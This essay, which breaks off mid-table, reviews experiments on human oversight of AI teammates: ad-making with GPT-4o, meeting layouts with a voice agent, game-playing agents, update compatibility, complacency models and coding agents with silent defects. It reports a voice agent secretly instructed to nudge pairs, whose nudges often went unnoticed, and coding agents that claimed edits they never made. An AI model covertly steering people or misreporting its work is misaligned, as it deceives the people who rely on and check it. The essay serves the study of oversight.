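Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied what happens when an agent replaces a human teammate. They randomly assigned 2,234 people in the United States to work with either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make ads for a think tank's annual report, using a chat window and a shared workspace. The agent could write, edit, and choose or generate images, but only the person could submit an ad. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an agent until afterwards.

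Ju and Aral report these differences:

| Measure | Human-AI pairs compared with human pairs |
|---|---|
| Messages per person | 62% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 25% higher |
| Share of social or emotional messages | 18% lower |
| Direct edits to the ad text per person | 62% fewer |
| Share of text work done by the partner | 58%, against 50% |
| Ads per person | 50% more |
| Text quality, on a seven-point scale | 0.33 higher |
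| Image quality, on a seven-point scale | 0.13 lower |

People mostly gave the agent instructions, such as asking for an image of a professional at a desk. People paired with another person made more small talk, but they also negotiated. In one exchange, a participant suggested blue, the other explained why green might work better, and they agreed to try both. Oversight doesn't require small talk, but it does require people to answer objections. Ju and Aral's categories don't show whether people raised fewer objections with the agent.

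The productivity gain is real, but it is a gain per person. If each member of a human pair makes 100 ads, the pair makes 200, while one person with an agent makes 150. The agent therefore replaced part of a second worker's output. It also replaced a second approver, because both members of a human pair had to confirm each ad. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment at Procter & Gamble, found that individuals with AI matched teams without it, which gives employers a reason to replace human teammates with AI. A person who works this way has no colleague on the task with whom to share doubts.

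The drop in editing is weaker evidence of poor oversight than it looks, because a good headline needs no edits and a person can read carefully without typing anything. Participants who recognized that their partner was an AI delegated more than those who didn't, but they also edited slightly more. Ju and Aral interpret the additional editing as possible extra oversight. But 94.5% of people with an AI partner recognized that it was an AI, so the comparison depends on about 70 people who did not.

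The human-AI pairs' ads were also more alike in wording, especially when people delegated more. This similarity can hide errors, because if an agent makes the same mistake for two colleagues, each may take the other's version as confirmation.

The two groups' ads performed about equally well in a field test on the social media platform X, where they drew about 4.9 million views. Better text attracted more clicks and better images lowered the cost of each click, so the groups' strengths offset each other. Neither the field test nor the ratings measured accuracy. The raters judged whether the text was clear, relevant and engaging, and an ad that misdescribed the report could have scored well on all three.

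### Borrowed words and attention

An AI's wording can carry over into conversations it takes no part in. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had 97 people use ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints and then discuss the work with an interviewer for about five minutes. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to suggest warm replies for some participants and formal ones for the others.

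People would share some words with ChatGPT simply because both had dealt with the same complaints. To account for this, Riedl and colleagues compared each person's speech with the words ChatGPT had shown that person and with the words it had shown someone in the other group. The average utterance contained 3.00 words that ChatGPT had shown the speaker and 2.79 that it had shown the other person. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = .02) but small, about one extra word in every five utterances.

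Picking up the word "sorry" from an AI teammate does no harm, but it is more worrying if people also let the AI direct their attention. Riedl and colleagues studied this in a second experiment with 69 people in 20 teams. The teams spent 40 minutes on a video call working out the hidden rules that made treasure chests "cursed". At fixed intervals, they heard a recorded voice that the researchers presented as an AI "Puzzle Master". The voice sounded either human or robotic, and it gave either helpful hints or misleading and irrelevant ones. Each of the four combinations had only five teams.

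Teams talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned, so a mistaken agent can draw a whole team towards the wrong part of a problem. Teams also adopted some of the voice's vocabulary. After a hint, their use of its terms for the main parts of the puzzle rose by six percentage points on average, and by 15 points when the voice was helpful and sounded human.

When the hints were unhelpful, teams tended to keep their own words for the main parts but adopt the AI's words for minor ones. Riedl and colleagues conclude that people can resist an AI's influence where they are paying attention and still be influenced where they are not. This is plausible, though the analysis covered only two minor terms. People evidently didn't have to accept the AI as a teammate to be influenced by it, since 77% of participants did not consider it part of the team.

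The effect of unhelpful hints depended on the AI's voice. With the robotic voice, team members agreed more about strategy, and their use of pronouns suggested a close group. With the human voice, they agreed less and rarely said "we". Riedl and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to unite against an AI that sounds like an outsider. If so, a natural-sounding agent may damage a team's shared understanding most when it is wrong, which is when team members most need to check their views with each other.

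Five teams per combination are too few to settle this, and the test of agreement about strategy treated teammates as independent of each other. The misleading hints could also have provided a direct test of oversight, but the main results cover vocabulary, attention and cohesion, not how often teams rejected a bad hint.

### Whether colleagues hear the agent together

The layout of a meeting can determine whether colleagues hear an agent's suggestions directly. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three layouts with a voice agent called Lisa. In the roundtable layout, Lisa sat at a virtual table and could speak at any time. In the peripheral layout, it stayed outside the circle until someone invited it in. In the breakout layout, each person consulted it in a private room.

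Eighteen pairs of people who already knew each other used all three layouts, for 12 to 15 minutes each. They discussed questions such as what a school on Mars should prioritize. The researchers assigned one member of each pair a flexible opinion and the other a strong one. Without telling the participants, the researchers also instructed Lisa to nudge each pair towards a third option.

When both people could hear Lisa, they questioned its suggestions together. The person with the strong opinion usually objected first, and the other person then started asking questions too. This is the most direct observation in these experiments of one person's doubt prompting another's.

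Politeness limited the effect. Participants admitted that they challenged Lisa less than they would have in private, because their partner was watching. In the peripheral layout, most pairs left Lisa at the table once they had invited it, even when it visibly frustrated them. Removing it took one click, but could also mean negotiating with a partner who wanted it to stay.

In the private rooms, people rarely argued with Lisa. They left if they disagreed, and they reported back mainly what supported their own view. Some asked Lisa for arguments against their partner. People often didn't notice Lisa's nudges because Lisa was also agreeing with them. One participant proposed a Japanese tea ceremony for a course on global citizenship, and Lisa praised the idea and connected it to trade routes. The pair had already agreed to focus on cultural experiences, but their discussion then centered on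 trade. The partner had heard only a summary, so they had little chance to notice where the change came from. One participant said the private rooms were the closest layout to how they already used generative AI.

Johnson and colleagues also asked participants about social loafing and vigilance. Answers from people with flexible opinions did not differ between layouts. People with strong opinions reported loafing least at the roundtable and looking for errors more in the peripheral layout than in the private rooms. The loafing result is borderline, because the published test statistic corresponds to *p* = .056, not the printed .046. The vigilance result is statistically stronger (*p* = .001), but participants answered those questions from memory at the end of a two-hour session.

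These results are reports of effort and don't measure how many errors people caught. The discussions had no correct answers, and every layout included the agent, so the experiment can't show whether pairs would have been more careful without it. Participants also rated Lisa's influence on their decisions about the same in all three layouts, but they often missed its nudges, so their ratings are a poor guide to its actual influence.

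### Agents that challenge or support a group

An agent can also raise doubts. Johnson and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an LLM played devil's advocate during a live discussion. By challenging the majority's view, it reduced groupthink and improved the group's decisions. This is closer to error correction than anything in the conversation studies, because it concerns the quality of the group's decisions. In another experiment they describe, by Alsobay and colleagues, groups with an LLM facilitator shared more information without becoming less cohesive. A well-designed agent may therefore encourage people to volunteer what they know, unlike the synthetic drone pilot.

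A supportive AI teammate can sometimes be more useful than one that disagrees. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) compared all-human groups with groups that had a supportive or a contrarian AI. The researchers scored how well people backed their claims with reasons or qualifications. The average was 0.86 with the supportive AI, 0.77 with the contrarian and 0.76 without an AI. Only the difference between the supportive AI groups and the all-human groups was significant (*p* = .03). This is somewhat good for oversight, since colleagues can check a claim more easily when they know the reasons for it.

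The longest of these experiments also compared a challenging agent with a supportive one. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams through a university course. The teams had weekly chats of about ten minutes, and the researchers analysed four sessions. In nine teams, the challenging agent asked "what if" questions when students agreed too quickly. In the other eight, the supportive agent invited quiet members to speak and pointed out overlooked contributions, but it did not evaluate ideas or propose solutions.

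Students rated the challenging agent as more helpful in every session. Their ratings followed how much the agent wrote each week, and their trust in AI before the course did not predict the ratings. This does not show that their trust was calibrated, because an agent that writes more is not necessarily right more often, and the researchers did not measure whether its contributions were correct.

After each session, students also rated how well their team combined ideas, built on them and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the supportive agent began below the others and finished above them (*p* = .015). The agent may have gradually drawn people into the discussion. But some students called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader", and the teams that found it least helpful improved the most, so they may have grown closer by putting up with it together. The study had no all-human teams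 for comparison, so we don't know how much students would have improved without an agent.

Students also expressed less agreement when replying to the agent than to classmates (*p* < .001). They may have examined its suggestions more critically, or they may just have left out the friendly "yes, great idea" they would have given a person, since their replies to the agent also contained fewer social words and exclamations. The challenging agent questioned the students' ideas, but nobody tested whether this made the students more likely to question the agent's.

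## Failing to predict what the teammate will do

People need to have a doubt before they can tell a colleague about it, and they mostly notice an error because it differs from what they expected. Someone who rides the same bus every day notices when the driver takes a wrong turn, while a tourist sees nothing odd. People similarly struggle to notice an agent's errors until they have a mental model of it.

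A person may be unable to predict the agent, or the agent may fail to anticipate the person, as with the synthetic drone pilot that didn't know what the photographer needed. An agent that doesn't anticipate people wastes their time, but they can often see it happening. Oversight suffers more directly when people can't predict the agent, because they can't tell its mistakes from actions they merely don't understand. They then have to check everything, which may take as long as doing the work themselves, or accept the work unchecked.

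### A card partner that experts could not read

In the cooperative card game *Hanabi*, two players build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player sees their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a token to give a hint about which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Three wrongly played cards end the game, and a perfect score is 25 points. Hints carry so little information that players have to work out why their partner gave a particular hint at that moment.

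In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 adults played three games of Hanabi with each of two agents, without being told which was which. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote, while Other-Play learned the game from practice. Agents that practise with copies of themselves tend to develop private codes. Other-Play's training method aims to prevent this so that the agent can play with strangers, but some versions still use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card, which a person would be very unlikely to guess.

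Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (*p* = .709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better and thought it was the better player. Only their ratings of mental workload did not clearly favor either agent, and some people found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on it. After the agent failed to act on several hints, one participant said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." Another participant scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

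Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognizing familiar situations, which doesn't work when a partner's moves fit no pattern they know. Novices may have rated the agent less harshly because they had fewer expectations for it to violate, so their ratings don't show that they predicted it any better. This matters for oversight because organizations tend to have experts supervise agents, and experts spot mistakes largely by knowing what a competent colleague would do.

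The experiment doesn't show that learned agents are always harder to predict than programmed ones. SmartBot uses common human conventions, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), so people may have liked it because it played as they did. Siu and colleagues asked participants whether they understood the agent's intentions, but didn't test whether they could predict its next move or recognize a bad one. With only 29 players and random decks, the experiment could also have missed a real difference in scores.

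### Agents that ignore what people offer

A team can also score well even when its agent fails to anticipate what people will do. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) studied this using *Overcooked*, a game in which two players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. In one kitchen, neither player could make a soup alone. In the other, each could, but passing onions across a counter was more efficient. The main study paired 31 students with four kinds of trained agent, all designed to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

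Biswas and colleagues counted how often one player's action made the other's possible. If add(*a*) is the set of facts that action *a* makes true, and pre(*b*) is the set of facts that must be true before action *b*, then *b* depends on *a* when

add(*a*) ⊆ pre(*b*)

For example, when a person puts an onion on the counter, "onion on counter" becomes true, which is required before the agent can pick the onion up. The exchange counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a served soup and the players haven't simply passed it back and forth.

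The agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of the exchanges that people started in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, and 37% to 41% in the kitchen where it was necessary, depending on the agent. The team's score correlated strongly with cooperation in the kitchen that required it (*r* = .81) but only weakly in the other (*r* = .19). The highest-scoring agent in the optional-cooperation kitchen averaged fewer than two constructive exchanges with its human partners. People evidently worked around the agents, and their work counted toward the team's score.

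The method counts any onion on the counter as an offer, so it may overstate the share of offers the agents ignored. Players can hold only one thing at a time, and a person may put an onion down just to free their hands. But when Biswas and colleagues paired the agents with a program that always used the counter to pass onions, the agents still ignored 76% to 100% of its offers, so miscounted offers don't fully explain the agents' poor response.

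Designers can probably make agents more responsive to their partners. When Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive exchanges while training three of the agents, these exchanges increased and task scores stayed about the same. These results come from training runs, not from games with people, and a more responsive agent isn't necessarily easier to predict. An agent that constantly adjusts to a person may be pleasant to work with and still make mistakes that nobody expects.

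### Replacing a familiar teammate

People also have to relearn how to predict a teammate when an agent replaces someone they know. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) tested this with a video game in which players run around collecting ingredients for a recipe. According to an interview with Kogut in Harvard Business Review (*When AI Teammates Come On Board*, 2024), 110 two-person teams played 12 one-minute rounds, with two teams on the same screen trying not to run into each other. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI player replaced one member of some teams.

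Playing alone, the AI collected 7.5 ingredients per round, compared with 6.4 for the average person, and only 3% of people outperformed it. But in the first round after the AI replaced one of two teammates, teams with the AI collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that teammates in the teams with the AI anticipated each other's movements less well and bumped into each other more.

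The comparison teams had no new member, so any newcomer might have had this effect. Kogut responds that all-human teams on the same screen also got worse when the neighbouring team received an AI, but an unfamiliar human player could get in the neighbours' way too. Motivation may also have contributed. Most participants (84%) preferred their human teammates, and Kogut says that the AI made teams less sociable, which reduced effort and trust.

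Highly skilled teams, however, collected slightly more with the AI. This is compatible with the *Hanabi* results, where experts criticized the learned agent most harshly but did not clearly score worse with it. Skilled people may be able to perform well with an agent they find strange, at least in a short game.

It is encouraging that the affected teams caught up after only about six minutes of play. But players notice a collision at once, whereas someone who accepts a contract with a missing clause may go a year without a chance to correct their mental model of the agent that drafted it.

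### Learning where an agent errs

A supervisor who knows which kinds of work an agent gets wrong can spend their time checking those, without having to predict everything the agent does. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". They tested how well people learn it.

Participants judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They had no way of judging the objects themselves. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that supplied the correct answer but earned nothing. If *q* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting earns an average of

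4*q* − 16(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 16 cents

This is positive only when *q* is above 0.8. A participant could therefore earn money only by working out when Marvin was reliable.

People did learn, but often only one part of the pattern at a time. For one participant, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the participant stopped trusting Marvin on those but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. They then learned about the blue ones, but made another mistake on a red one. Most of their mistakes came before round 45. After that, they distrusted Marvin's answers on all small circles.

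Teams scored higher when Marvin, the AI teammate, erred on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it erred on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally scored lower when the objects had more features, because there were more possible error patterns. Two AIs with the same accuracy can therefore produce different team results, depending on how easily people can learn where the errors are.

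Participants also chose better when Marvin's errors were more consistent. In some conditions, Marvin was always right outside the pattern and wrong on 70%, 85% or all of the objects inside it. The share of participants who chose correctly rose towards 100% in these conditions, although more slowly when the errors were less consistent. In another condition, where Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the pattern and 15% of those outside, the share stayed close to 50%.

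The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Outside the pattern, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting its answer earned an average of only 1 cent (20 × 0.85 − 16), and even a participant who understood the pattern perfectly had very little reason to trust it. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove people who weren't trying. This probably also excluded some people who tried and failed, so the results may make learning look easier than it is.

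*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)* reports that people who won more often were also better at estimating the agent's abilities. Understanding the agent may have helped them win, or they may have understood it better because they were good players.

Marvin's participants learned after every choice whether they had been right, which is the greatest difference from most office work. A person who accepts work with a silent defect gets no such correction. Someone who never opens an agent's spreadsheets will see no errors in them and may even conclude that the agent is especially good at spreadsheets.

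### When an update moves the errors

Even an accurate mental model of an AI can go out of date when developers update the AI. The new version may make fewer errors overall but make new ones in cases where people have learned to trust it. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They showed that a more accurate but incompatible update can make the team perform worse.

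Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 invoices a month, of which 200 are in foreign currencies. It gets 80 of the foreign invoices wrong and none of the domestic ones. The clerk who supervises it has learned this, so they check every foreign invoice and ignore the rest. They catch nine out of ten errors in the invoices they check. Then the developer releases a new version of the agent, and the clerk keeps checking only the foreign invoices.

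| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 200 foreign invoices | 80 | 10 |
| Errors in 800 domestic invoices | 0 | 40 |
| Agent's accuracy | 92% | 95% |
| Errors the clerk corrects | 72 | 9 |
| Errors that reach customers | 8 | 41 |

The new version of the agent makes 30 fewer errors, but five times as many reach customers, even though the clerk works as hard and reads as carefully as before. If the new version's ten errors on foreign invoices are all on ones that the old version also got wrong, the update's compatibility is 880/920, or about 96%, but the remaining 4% contains the 40 errors that nobody looks for.

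Telling the clerk about the change may not be enough. The new version gets 5% of foreign invoices and 5% of domestic ones wrong, so checking the 200 foreign invoices is now no better than checking 200 at random. To let only eight errors through again, the clerk would have to check about 933 invoices. If the 40 domestic errors were instead all among, say, 100 invoices with discounts, a clerk who knew this could check those and the foreign ones, 300 in all, and let only five errors through. An update can therefore make people's knowledge obsolete, or it can leave them with no useful pattern to learn, which is harder to fix.

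Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They propose training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old one got right. The resulting updates were more compatible and still accurate, though a developer may have to give up some accuracy for compatibility. A company that rents an agent can't retrain it, but it can run last month's work through the new version and look for new errors before anyone relies on it.

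Developers can also tell users what to look for. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes "behavior descriptions", which tell people how an AI performs on particular kinds of cases. With such a description, people wouldn't have to discover each weakness through a harmful mistake. But someone has to find the weaknesses first, and a description of the old version would mislead the clerk after the update.

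### LLM agents that misjudge a partner

Unlike the agents in the cooking game, LLM agents can read a description of what their partner is doing, which might make it easier to predict what the partner will do next. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two LLM agents write software together. Because neither partner was human, the results don't directly show how well such agents anticipate people.

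In each of the 652 tasks, two agents had to add different features to the same program. The features were compatible but often involved the same parts of the code. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two versions and tested whether both features worked. Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often. In a test of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

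Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find out why they failed. In 21 (42%), one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it weren't. For example, one agent said where it would insert a set of global filters, and its partner went ahead as though that code would not exist. In another 16 (32%), an agent didn't do what it had promised. The remaining 13 (26%) were failures of communication, such as an unanswered question. With counts this small, a different sample could easily put the three categories in a different order.

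Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes an agent that warned its partner that the partner's plan would cause a conflict. The partner sent a detailed reply that took the other agent's work into account, then did what it had been warned against. Zhu, one of the researchers, had expected agents that could write English to coordinate more closely, but found that their fluency often masked failures. A person could make the same mistake about an agent, because it is natural to believe one that answers "understood, I'll work around your changes".

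Khatua and colleagues think that working with people takes the same abilities as working with other agents. This is plausible but unproven. A person may notice a misunderstanding that another agent would miss, and can insist on an answer. But people often leave out what they think is obvious, leaving an agent with even less information than its partners had in these tasks.

### Whether stated plans make an agent predictable

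LLM agents can say what they are about to do, which the game-playing agents in the older experiments couldn't. This is a serious reason to doubt that those experiments apply to LLM agents. If an agent states its plan in advance, a person doesn't need dozens of rounds to learn its habits. They can object before the work begins and compare the result with the plan afterwards.

Sharing a plan may reduce conflicts between agents' changes. In *CooperBench*, changes conflicted in 29.4% of attempts when the first message contained a plan and in 51.5% when it didn't, and the pattern held at seven of eight difficulty levels. But *CooperBench* didn't assign agents to plan first, so the agents that did may have been doing better for other reasons. Letting agents exchange messages reduced conflicts for most models but did not significantly improve the success rate.

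Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where to make a change from what the change should be. In one task, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed which values their code should use. Their edits fitted together as text, but the program still failed. A person who approves a plan can make the same mistake, because a list of files and steps is easy to agree to and may leave out the decision that matters.

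Agents also didn't always do what they said they would. In one failed attempt, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later said it had, but the code was missing from the merged program. Broken promises accounted for about a third of the failures the researchers read closely, but the sample contained no successful attempts, so this isn't the rate at which agents break promises. In the failed attempt above, the agent's partner couldn't open its copy of the code to look. A human supervisor usually can, so a person who looks should find a broken promise more easily.

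Explanations have a similar limitation. They increased compliance in the drone re-routing experiment that Lyons and colleagues describe, which is useful if the software's proposals are good, but doesn't show that people became better at recognizing bad ones. Bansal and colleagues point out that an explanation can describe how a system works without making clear when it will fail, and that reading one can take as long as doing the task from scratch.

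An agent may also surprise its teammates by following an outdated plan exactly. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) argue that a written plan can stay in a shared folder long after its meaning for the work has changed. People would often ask whether the plan still holds, but in research by Shaikh and colleagues, which the paper cites, language models did less than people to confirm that both sides understood each other. Lindley and colleagues draw on two studies of teams and their own experience with a shared workspace, but they have not yet tested their argument.

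Comparing an agent's work with its plan can reveal only where the agent departed from the plan. The agent that edited the charity-dinner document could have announced that it would shorten the text and then done so. That plan wouldn't have mentioned the seating limit, so the chair would have had no reason to check that it was still there. A more useful plan would have listed the facts the edit had to keep, including the 80 seats, so the chair could have searched for each one in the new version.

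## Checking less when the agent is usually right

Over-reliance means accepting an agent's output when checking it would have shown it to be wrong. It can happen even when a person knows what to look for. If the agent has kept the 80 seats in each of the last twenty documents, opening the twenty-first to make sure starts to feel like a waste of time. People may check less because a colleague is checking too, but over-reliance also appears in people who supervise a machine alone.

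### Steady automation and missed faults

The classic evidence comes from a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 adults, describes the design in detail. NASA's system for classifying aviation incidents already had a category called "complacency", meaning a lack of vigilance caused by wrongly assuming all was well.

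Participants used a joystick to keep a target centered and pumped fuel between tanks, while a program watched four gauges for them. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of the gauges drifted from its normal position. Usually a red light came on and the program corrected the fault in four seconds. When the program missed a fault, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

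For some participants, the program caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The researchers told everyone to focus on steering and fuel. They also warned that the program was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch any faults it missed.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. From the second block on, people with the steady program caught significantly fewer of the faults it missed. People with the changeable program caught more than 80% after the fourth block. In the last two of the twelve blocks, the researchers switched the program off, so participants had to find every fault themselves. The steady group improved but still didn't catch up. The steady group also steered and managed fuel no better than the changeable group,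 so checking the gauges less had not improved their other work.

In the experiment reported in 1992, people monitored the program worse because it was consistent, whether or not it was good. The experiment is often cited as proof of something slightly different, that we monitor reliable machines badly. But people whose steady program missed seven faults in every block monitored no better than people whose steady program missed two. There were only about six people at each steady level, so the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate difference between them. Still, it suggests that people can get used to a mediocre agent if its error rate never changes.

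In the 1993 paper, people detected faults very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, regardless of the program's reliability. This offers little reassurance for offices, where people usually give work to an agent so that they can do something else.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

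### When a check is worth the time

Checking a good agent less is not necessarily a failure, because checking takes time that may be more useful for other work. To judge whether someone should have checked more, we need to know what the skipped checks would have achieved.

Let *p* be the chance that a piece of work contains an error, *d* the chance that a check catches it, *C* the cost of an error that gets through and *k* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

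*p* × *d* × *C* > *k*

Strictly, *C* is the extra cost of dealing with the error later instead of now.

Suppose an agent enters delivery addresses for a furniture shop and gets one in 100 wrong. A check takes a minute and catches nine errors in ten, and each wrong address that gets through takes the staff three hours to fix. The average check saves 0.01 × 0.9 × 180, or 1.62 minutes, so it is worth the minute it takes. If the agent improves to one error in 200, the average check saves only 0.81 minutes, and the staff should stop checking. The break-even point is about one error in 160.

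So checking less is not a mistake in itself, but a supervisor usually knows *k* well and has to guess the rest. They can't estimate *p* from errors they never looked for. *C* often falls on somebody else, such as the driver who has to go back for the sofa. Skipping the check can therefore make sense for a clerk who counts only their own time, even when it costs the shop money.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends this calculation from whether to check to how long. In Lijo's model, a person who checks for *V* minutes finds an error that is there with probability 1 − *e*^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If an error costs *c* minutes when it gets through and *R* minutes to repair when someone catches it, checking pays only when the agent's error rate *q* is above

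*q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

Above that threshold, the best checking time is κ ln(*q*/*q*†). In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with later, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

| Agent's error rate | Best checking time | Work that goes out with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
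| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

The last column shows, surprisingly, that when the agent's error rate falls from 20% to 2%, just as many errors reach the customer if a person checks the ideal amount. The whole improvement goes into saving the person time, more than eleven minutes per task. Fewer errors get through only once the agent is so good that the ideal amount of checking is zero.

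That assumes the person knows the error rate. Suppose the agent is wrong 10% of the time but its supervisor believes it is wrong 1% of the time. They check for less than a minute and let through ten times as many errors. They save about 12 minutes of checking per task, but after the extra errors are dealt with, the total loss is about 33 minutes per task. If they had instead believed the agent was ten times worse than it is, they would have lost only about seven minutes to unnecessary checking. With numbers like these, overestimating the error rate wastes much less time than underestimating it.

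A person also has to check a lot of work before they can justify stopping. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, they need to check 352 pieces of the same kind of work and find no errors. Few people who say they trust an agent have checked nearly that much.

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked drafts written by another AI, so the results are not direct evidence about people. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate.

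The calculation doesn't fully justify the lack of checking in the flight simulator. Averaged over the session, the steady and changeable programs missed the same number of faults, about 4.5 per block, and a missed fault had the same consequences in both groups. By the formula, both groups should have monitored about equally, but the group with the changeable program caught far more faults. Arguably, though, a changeable program gives people more reason to keep looking, since they need to find out whether it has got worse.

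*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* also casts doubt on the word "complacency". It calculates how often people in such a simulation should check the automated task and compares this with earlier data. People with steady, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Poor detection may therefore come from poor monitoring, even when people are still making an effort.

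### Looking without seeing

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports an experiment that measured separately how much people looked and how much they noticed. In it, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others received each picture after an industrial robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected the board and marked the defects in red. Panda only moved as if it were inspecting the boards, and the researchers had placed the marks.

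The software blurred each picture except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of a board each person looked at and for how long. Panda marked all 72 defects in the first three blocks of pictures. After participants had watched it make no mistakes for about an hour, it missed five of the 24 defects in the last block.

People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, while people working with the robot found 3.3. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they searched or how much of the boards they uncovered. Both uncovered around nine-tenths of each picture and took about 19 seconds per picture at first and 11 by the end. They also gave similar ratings of their effort, performance and how responsible they felt.

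Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot kept moving the mouse in the usual way but paid less attention to what it uncovered. They compare this with an earlier experiment on an automated assistant, in which people opened the information that would have exposed an error but missed the error and did not know what they had just looked at.

In the checking calculation, the robot left *k* unchanged but lowered *d* from about 0.85 to 0.66, so the company pays the same amount for a worse inspection. The error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile rises by about 28%. A manager who looked at the records would see nothing wrong, because every picture had been open for the usual time.

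Lack of practice may also explain some of the difference. By the last block, people working alone had found dozens of unmarked defects, while people with the robot had never needed to find one. This would also be a problem at work, but it calls for a different solution. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper's reported *p* = .029 suggests, because the test statistic (*Z* = −1.83) corresponds to about .07 in an ordinary two-sided test.

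Cymek and colleagues think the result may be social loafing, because the robot was a team partner. No group in the experiment received the same marks from ordinary software, so it can't show whether being on a "team" mattered. People might search just as inattentively after any machine that had been right for an hour.

### Silent defects from a coding agent

People checking the gauges and circuit boards knew what an error would look like, but an LLM agent's work can be wrong in ways that nobody listed beforehand. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check such work in an experiment with 36 participants who knew at least basic Python.

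Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote its changes directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Their code had to pass an automatic check before they could submit it, but they were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functionality.

The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two of the tasks its code was correct, and in two it failed the automatic check, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. For example, one task asked for a running total of each member's charges, and the defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the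 total wasn't zero. Rerunning the example that came with the task might have shown nothing wrong.

Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The rate ranged from one in twelve on the hardest task to nine in twelve on the refunds task. The average therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and it isn't a reliable estimate of the share people would catch at work.

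Almost everyone did some checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the automatic check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what went wrong in the other 43 cases, where the defect survived:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
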